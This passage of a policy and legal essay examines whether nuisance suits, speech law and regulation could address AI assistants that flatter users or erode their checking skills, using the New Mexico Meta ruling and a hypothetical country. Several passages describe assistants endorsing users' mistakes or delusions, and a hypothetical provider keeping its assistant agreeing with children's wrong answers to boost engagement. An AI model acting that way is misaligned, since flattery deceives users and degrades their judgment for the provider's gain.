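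Section 230 would probably protect an AI company less than it protected Meta. The last part of Biedscheid's test is whether the information came from somebody else, and an assistant's answer comes from the company's own model. The company could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user's question shaped the answer. That argument is reasonable when an assistant quotes a web page but much weaker when the assistant tells a user that their plan is brilliant, since no third party wrote that.

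During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content an AI generates. His remark is not binding, but it fits the text of the statute. The TikTok ruling that Biedscheid cited supports the same conclusion, because it denied immunity to a company that had only selected somebody else's video, which is a smaller contribution than writing the answer.

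Losing Section 230 protection would affect the remedy as well as liability. Section 230 was one reason the court did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, and without it a court would have more freedom to order changes to an assistant's design. The First Amendment would remain an obstacle and could become a bigger one, because an answer that counts as the company's own under Section 230 may also count as the company's own speech.

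### What a court could repair

Applying the terms of New Mexico's injunction to AI assistants would do almost nothing to protect users' judgment. A typical user in the invented country spends an hour a day with an assistant, or about 30 hours a month. Meta's teenage users are allowed 90, so the same cap would not affect that user. An assistant can also make someone stop checking figures without like counts or midnight notifications. The safety banners would be easy to copy, but people already half know most of what would be on them.

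A less prominent part of the order would transfer better to AI. Meta has to report how often it detects new images of child sexual abuse, and it must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the five years. A court could ask how often each assistant corrects a mistake planted in a user's message, then require a similar improvement. This would avoid the vagueness that caused New Mexico's requests about algorithms to fail. The court would need to specify whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points, because an assistant that now corrects 60% of planted mistakes would have to reach 63% under the first reading and 65% under the second.

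The attorney general could also sue all three providers together. Biedscheid repeatedly declined to impose rules on Meta that its rivals would escape, and noted that strict age checks on one company would push users to others. An order covering the whole market would remove that objection until a new assistant launched. A provider might still abandon a small state rather than redesign its product for it. Gioino recalls that Meta threatened in April to withdraw its apps from New Mexico.

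Money would be harder to use well. New Mexico's fund pays for psychiatrists and counselors who already know how to treat depression. Nobody has tested a treatment for people who have stopped checking things, so a court would be paying for an experiment. The five-year limit would also be a problem if the injunction did not work. If the failure rate kept rising by 1.5 points a year, another 3.75 million adults would be missing the error after five years, and under Biedscheid's reasoning the fund should not have to provide for them.

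### Should the reasoning extend to AI?

A government could argue that New Mexico has already accepted most of the unusual features of the AI case. Meta's products were lawful and useful. The harm was spread over many people, and other companies and causes unrelated to technology contributed to it. If a court can trace part of a state's teenage depression to two apps among many, it should be able to trace a measured fall in checking skills to three companies that account for all AI use. The invented country also has test results from before the assistants arrived, and it faces a weaker Section 230 defense. Without nuisance law, its people may have no claim, because no individual can prove an injury.

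The factory analogy is the best argument against extending the judgment to AI. A factory can put a filter on its chimney and go on making the same product. A company can likewise train an assistant to stop flattering users by endorsing their mistakes, and it will still answer questions. But deskilling comes from the product itself, because users lose practice when the assistant does the work for them. An order to give hints instead of answers would interfere with production, and Biedscheid agreed with Meta that a court may not do that.

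The judgment can reasonably extend to AI flattery if a state can show that flattery causes serious public harm, but it offers little support for a case about deskilling. In a deskilling case, a government might seek a smaller remedy, such as an optional practice mode. That would leave the rest of the product unchanged, but the people who most needed practice would be the least likely to turn it on.

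New Mexico also had evidence that a state suing over adults' judgment might never find, and Meta's own documents were especially damaging. A 2020 presentation had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another to "Less Time Spent". Witnesses described a report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay were "addictive-like", and a 2022 presentation classified 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users as having problematic use. In the federal trial, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified about internal surveys of how often users met harmful content, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). An AI company may have similar research on flattery, since it can count how often users return, but it is less likely to have tested whether they can still check a paragraph without AI.

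The state could show diagnosed illness as well. Its witnesses spoke of depression, eating disorders and suicide attempts, which doctors record and the public takes seriously. A tendency to miss wrong numbers is not a medical diagnosis. Many of the victims were also children. One school head told the court that a blackmailer on Instagram had targeted his 15-year-old son. A judge will have far less sympathy for a 40-year-old accountant who chose an assistant, liked it and became careless, and it is much easier to argue that the accountant knew what they were doing.

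A state that wanted to test the theory should therefore start with assistants that flatter schoolchildren. Teachers can compare students' work with and without an assistant, and public schools would pay to reteach them. If the state also learned from a provider's records that the company kept its assistant agreeing with children's wrong answers because those children came back more often, the case would be much like New Mexico's.

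## Free speech, personal choice and who defines good judgment

A state that sued a company over an assistant that flatters schoolchildren would face a free speech objection that the owner of a polluting factory could not raise. An assistant produces only words or pictures, and in the United States a government that restricts words has to satisfy the First Amendment. People also choose to use these assistants, and many would resent a government that graded how well they think. Objections like these apply to all of the legal tools, from impact assessments to nuisance suits.

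### Is an assistant's answer speech?

The US Supreme Court has never decided how free speech protections apply to regulating AI's gradual effects on human judgment. Its closest case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority also said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to improve the balance of opinions. The majority left open whether this holds for a feed that only gives people more of what they have clicked on. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decisions to an AI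 model.

Barrett's question soon mattered in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had talked with one of its characters for months. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold, that early in the case, that a language model's output is speech (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). FIRE, a free speech group, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the judge had relied too much on Barrett's opinion. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *The Listener’s First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law as though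 ChatGPT's output were a publisher's speech.

Lyons argues that many chatbot answers are protected speech. The best argument for this view is EFF's point that people have a right to receive information even from a speaker who has no right to say it. A state that banned assistants from explaining evolution would be censoring the people who asked, whether or not a language model can "speak". Courts will probably accept this argument in some form. OpenAI has already raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

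Legal protection for AI speech would not make it immune from liability. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, writes that the outcome should depend on a rule's purpose and how enforcing it would affect speech.

### Rules about content and rules about design

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies the state cited showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) sees the decision as a defense against lawmakers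 who are tempted to give new media less protection. The evidence on AI and judgment includes experiments, but experiments with 15-minute sessions would probably not satisfy the court that decided *Brown*.

Courts are more lenient toward a rule that applies regardless of the speech's content. Under intermediate scrutiny, such a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts are even more lenient when a law requires a company to disclose plain, undisputed facts about its product.

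| Rule for an AI assistant | Likely review if answers are speech | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not endorse users' mistaken opinions | Strict | A judge has to decide which opinions are mistaken |
| Give a hint before the full answer | Uncertain | It covers every subject but delays true information |
| Send no notifications at night | Intermediate | It applies to any message |
| Warn that using AI weakens judgment | Intermediate | Scientists still dispute the claim |
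| Publish how often the assistant corrects planted mistakes | Lenient | It is a fact about the product, if people accept the test |

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. California's SB 976 requires parental consent before children can see personalized feeds, and by default limits them to an hour a day. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block it. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, criticized the ruling in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected* (2026) for giving a platform's choice to recommend posts less constitutional protection than its choice to block them. Masnick (2026) also objects that the law lets the state's attorney general decide how websites must check ages, which could mean intrusive checks on everyone.

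Courts have ruled differently on whether platforms can be required to hide like counts. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to hide them from teenagers, reasoning that like counts and notifications are "least connected with platform content". Meta itself adds the count, and hiding it doesn't change the post. But in September 2025 a federal appeals court had blocked a similar rule in SB 976, finding that it was not the least restrictive way to protect children's mental health.

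A rule against AI flattery is easiest to defend when it concerns facts. A court can tell that an assistant has endorsed a wrong sum without taking a side on a matter of opinion. If the assistant tells a user that quitting their job is a great idea, the court would have to reject an opinion. An AI company's own defenses would also conflict. Under the EU's ban on manipulation, it would want to argue that flattery is an accidental by-product of training on users' ratings, but in an American court it would want to argue that its assistant's answers express the company's own choices. The first claim makes the second less believable, because *Moody* left open how far the Constitution protects a system that only gives people what they respond to. The company could still invoke its users' right to hear the flattery.

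Disclosure rules have their own limits. California requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend it but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed. In a brief supporting the law, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

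A required warning about deskilling would be harder to defend in court than a required list of datasets. In 2023 the same appeals court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not think glyphosate caused cancer. American lawmakers also have to draft risk assessment requirements carefully. In 2024 that court blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because it made companies judge content on the state's behalf. A duty to measure whether users can still spot a wrong total would avoid this problem, because it concerns users' skills rather than the content they read.

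### Judges as product managers

Even people who dislike Meta have criticized the New Mexico order. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to states using public nuisance law to get judges to redesign services that consist of speech. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, says nuisance suits over advertising, policy advocacy and now algorithms put nuisance law on a "collision course" with the First Amendment.

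In Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026), Masnick calls the judge's order against Meta scary, even though he thinks Meta is a terrible company. He argues that judges do not understand the tradeoffs in designing software. For example, a time limit for teenagers requires checking every user's age. He considers the order's mandatory warnings compelled speech and its ban on some features suppression of speech. He also says that most research does not support the judge's view of social media, and that another judge might have believed the other side's experts.

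The order is a less dramatic takeover than Masnick's title suggests. Masnick admits that Meta had suggested many of the changes, and Biedscheid wrote that the measures on addictive use were "in large measure" Meta's own proposals. Biedscheid also left the algorithms alone, partly because of the First Amendment. And courts often have to choose between experts, in cases about drugs, bridges and surgery.

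His warning applies better to AI. A judge can order a 90-hour limit in one sentence and leave it in place for five years. But an order about how an assistant responds to mistakes would need a test, a passing score and probably a new version of both whenever the company changed its model. The judge would end up managing the product or appointing somebody to do it.

Penalties can also change what companies say. Inserra (2026), in *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, predicts that platforms will promise less and remove more content. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* expects AI developers facing broad liability to restrict some of the answers that people find most useful. If liability led an assistant to refuse every question about medicine, its users would get more practice at looking things up, but few of them would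 welcome the change.

### Freedom of thought in Europe

European law also protects speech, but courts there apply a different test. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict expression if the restriction is set out in law, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Governments have more room to restrict commercial speech. A European court could therefore weigh the benefit of giving hints first against the drawbacks of delay, without having to fit the rule into an American legal category.

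Article 9 of the Convention also protects freedom of thought. A state may limit how people act on their beliefs, but not what they think. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that personalized persuasion by algorithms could affect people's "cognitive autonomy". A 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, divided freedom of thought into four parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, they may not be punished for them, their thoughts may not be impermissibly altered, and states should provide an environment where people can think freely.

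Courts have rarely had to say when influence becomes impermissible. One of the few useful cases is *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Greece had convicted a Jehovah's Witness for trying to convert the wife of an Orthodox cantor, and the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated Article 9. The Court accepted that a state may act against improper methods, such as putting pressure on people in distress, but found that the Greek courts had not shown that the man used any.

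By that standard, an assistant that kept a lonely user coming back by endorsing their delusions might be using an improper method, while one that correctly adds up figures plainly is not. Shaheed's fourth part, the supportive environment, could extend to deskilling, but it recommends what states should provide and gives a user little basis for a lawsuit. The right to freedom of thought also limits regulators. A government that made people take a test of their judgment and punished those who failed would come much closer to violating that right than any assistant in the invented country has.

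### Choosing to lose a skill

Most adults can no longer do long division quickly, and hardly anyone wants a law about it. People gave up the skill because calculators were better, and they spent the time they saved on other things. The users in the invented country might be making the same sensible trade.

Suppose each of the 30 million users values an assistant at $10 a month more than it costs them. Together they gain $3.6 billion a year. The losses anyone in the country has priced so far are $60 million in overlooked wrong charges and $15 million in extra work for the tax office, so the gain is 48 times these losses. The loss would exceed the gain only if the 3 million additional adults who miss the error each cost somebody more than $1,200 a year on average. Few everyday mistakes are that expensive, though a wrong dose in a hospital easily could be.

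One reply is that judgment differs from arithmetic because people need it to make any choice. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, gave this reply some support in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should not enforce a contract by which someone sells themselves into slavery, because they could then make no further choices. He also wrote that our mental powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used".

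The reply is weaker than it seems, because a ten-point loss is a reason for concern but does not show that competent adults need someone else to decide for them. Users can stop whenever they like, and half of them still catch the error. If missing it showed that a person could not choose for themselves, the same would be true of 8 million people who have never used an assistant.

Losing the ability to check is still different from losing the ability to do long division. Someone who cannot divide can easily find out whether a calculator works. But people use checking to decide which tools to trust, so they may not notice that they have lost the skill. This supports telling people about the loss, and perhaps offering them a way to test themselves, more than it supports overriding their choice.

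Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self* (1986) defends protecting people from choices that are not really voluntary, for example because they were deceived, but not from choices that are merely unwise. This argument covers hidden flattery, which deceives users, but not deskilling when users want the finished answers they get and understand the risk.

The other reply is that one person's lost skill can hurt someone else. This argument is much stronger, but only in some settings. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover from trouble. Few people would call that paternalism, since it is meant to protect passengers. The same reasoning applies to nurses and auditors, but less well to jurors and voters. Everyone depends on their judgment, but no free country requires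 voters to practice it.

### Who writes the test

Governments have tested citizens' competence before, with bad results. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Officials chose the passages and graded the answers, so they could fail anyone they wanted. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

A regulator who decides what good judgment is could come to favor people who agree with the government, even though nobody is proposing to take the vote away from people who miss a planted error. American politicians already accuse each other of this. When xAI sued to block Colorado's law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, the Justice Department joined on its side. Both said the law would force developers to build in "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado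 AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Yet the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, from the same administration, would have a federal agency decide when a company has steered its model away from the truth, and the other party would inherit that power whenever it took office.

Regulators may also stop listening to the people they protect. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that regulators, companies and clinicians presume that people who form something like a relationship with a chatbot are confused, then treat any disagreement as further evidence of confusion, "converting testimony into symptom". They accept that some of these users come to serious harm. For example, OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many said they knew what they had been talking to and still felt a loss, and commentators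 took their complaints as proof of dangerous dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann think this treatment most harms neurodivergent people and others whose ways of thinking institutions already distrust.

They usefully distinguish limiting what a product does, such as ordering an assistant to stop endorsing wrong sums, from correcting how a person experiences it, such as showing a pop-up that tells users their attachment is an illusion. The pop-up ought to need much better evidence. They also note that doctors who prescribe potentially addictive drugs screen each patient for risk instead of presuming that every patient is compromised.

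But users cannot report errors they never noticed, even though they are the best judges of whether a chatbot comforts them. An outside test is therefore fairer for detecting such errors than for assessing emotional attachment, provided that it measures something narrow.

The planted-error test can be narrow enough that nobody has to accept an official version of the facts. It could include only errors that a reader can find within the text itself, such as a total that does not match the figures above it. Official versions can change quickly, as US advice on masks did in 2020. In February the Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, and by early April the government was recommending that people wear face coverings. A test from March that counted "masks help" as an error would have penalized readers whose views matched the later advice.

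Even a narrow test can reward the wrong thing. Someone who distrusts every paragraph will catch every error. Suppose the researchers in the invented country add an equal number of paragraphs with no mistakes:

| Group | Errors caught | Clean paragraphs wrongly flagged | Paragraphs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Users | 50% | 10% | 70% |

With these results, the users are better judges overall, and the non-users only seem better because they are more suspicious. If both groups had wrongly flagged 10%, the non-users would be ahead, 75% to 70%. Publishing only the first column could promote cynicism, so a government should publish both kinds of mistake, keep the results anonymous and let an independent statistical office write the questions. The test would not measure whether people choose careers or spouses wisely, and a government probably shouldn't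 try to measure that.

### Acting early or waiting

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against new statutes for new technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press, comic books and video games. He argues that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies shape the rules because they care about them more than the average voter does, and that agencies revise rules so slowly that the rules outlast the reasons for them. One of his examples is Mississippi's law requiring social media companies to verify ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, while the large companies that the law mainly targeted could afford to comply.

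Dickinson would rely instead on general law that judges adapt case by case: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." This argument is quite persuasive for flattery that a company hides from its users, since the law of deception already covers much of it. For deskilling, it assumes that someone could prove harm, which is in doubt. Judge-made law develops when an injured person sues, and in the invented country nobody can show that they are one of the 3 million, so the right case might never come.

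Judges are not always restrained, either. The New Mexico order rested on a 1963 statute and centuries-old nuisance doctrine, the kind of general law Dickinson prefers, yet it specifies the hours when teenagers may receive notifications. Biedscheid himself thought some of the problem was not for a court to solve. When he refused to order stricter age checks, he pointed out that Britain, the EU and Australia had set their limits through parliaments.

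The case for acting early depends on how hard the damage is to undo. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown, but that by the time they are known, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Suppose the invented country waits four years for better evidence while the failure rate keeps rising by 1.5 points a year. Another 3 million adults will then miss the error. If their skill returns within weeks of a change in the assistants, waiting will have caused only four years of extra mistakes, but if it does not return, the extra mistakes will continue.

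No one knows which is true for adults, and children may never have developed the skill in the first place. If 700,000 people in the country turn 18 each year, 2.8 million will reach adulthood in the four years before the evidence is available.

But a bad rule can be hard to undo as well, especially once companies have designed their products around it. A legislature can reduce this risk by making its rules expire. If a rule about assistants lapsed after three years unless renewed, legislators would at least have to look at the test results. Testing carries little of the risk Dickinson describes, since it does not require companies to build their products in a particular way.

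### Washington and the states

Americans also disagree about whether states or Congress should regulate AI's effects on judgment. Most of the existing American rules come from the states, and companies complain about having to follow fifty sets of them. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

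In December 2025, President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, which sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The Colorado lawsuit appears to be the first in which the government tried to invalidate a state AI law under this policy. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every such move since the order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a president can't do so alone. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given it.

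Congress has not passed anything yet. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, the three main bills on advanced AI, including a revised one from Trahan, would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

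The patchwork of state rules is a nuisance for companies, but it helps researchers study harm that develops slowly. If some states require AI systems to give hints before answers and others do not, researchers can compare their residents' test scores over several years. A single national rule, or a national ban on such rules, would make that comparison impossible.
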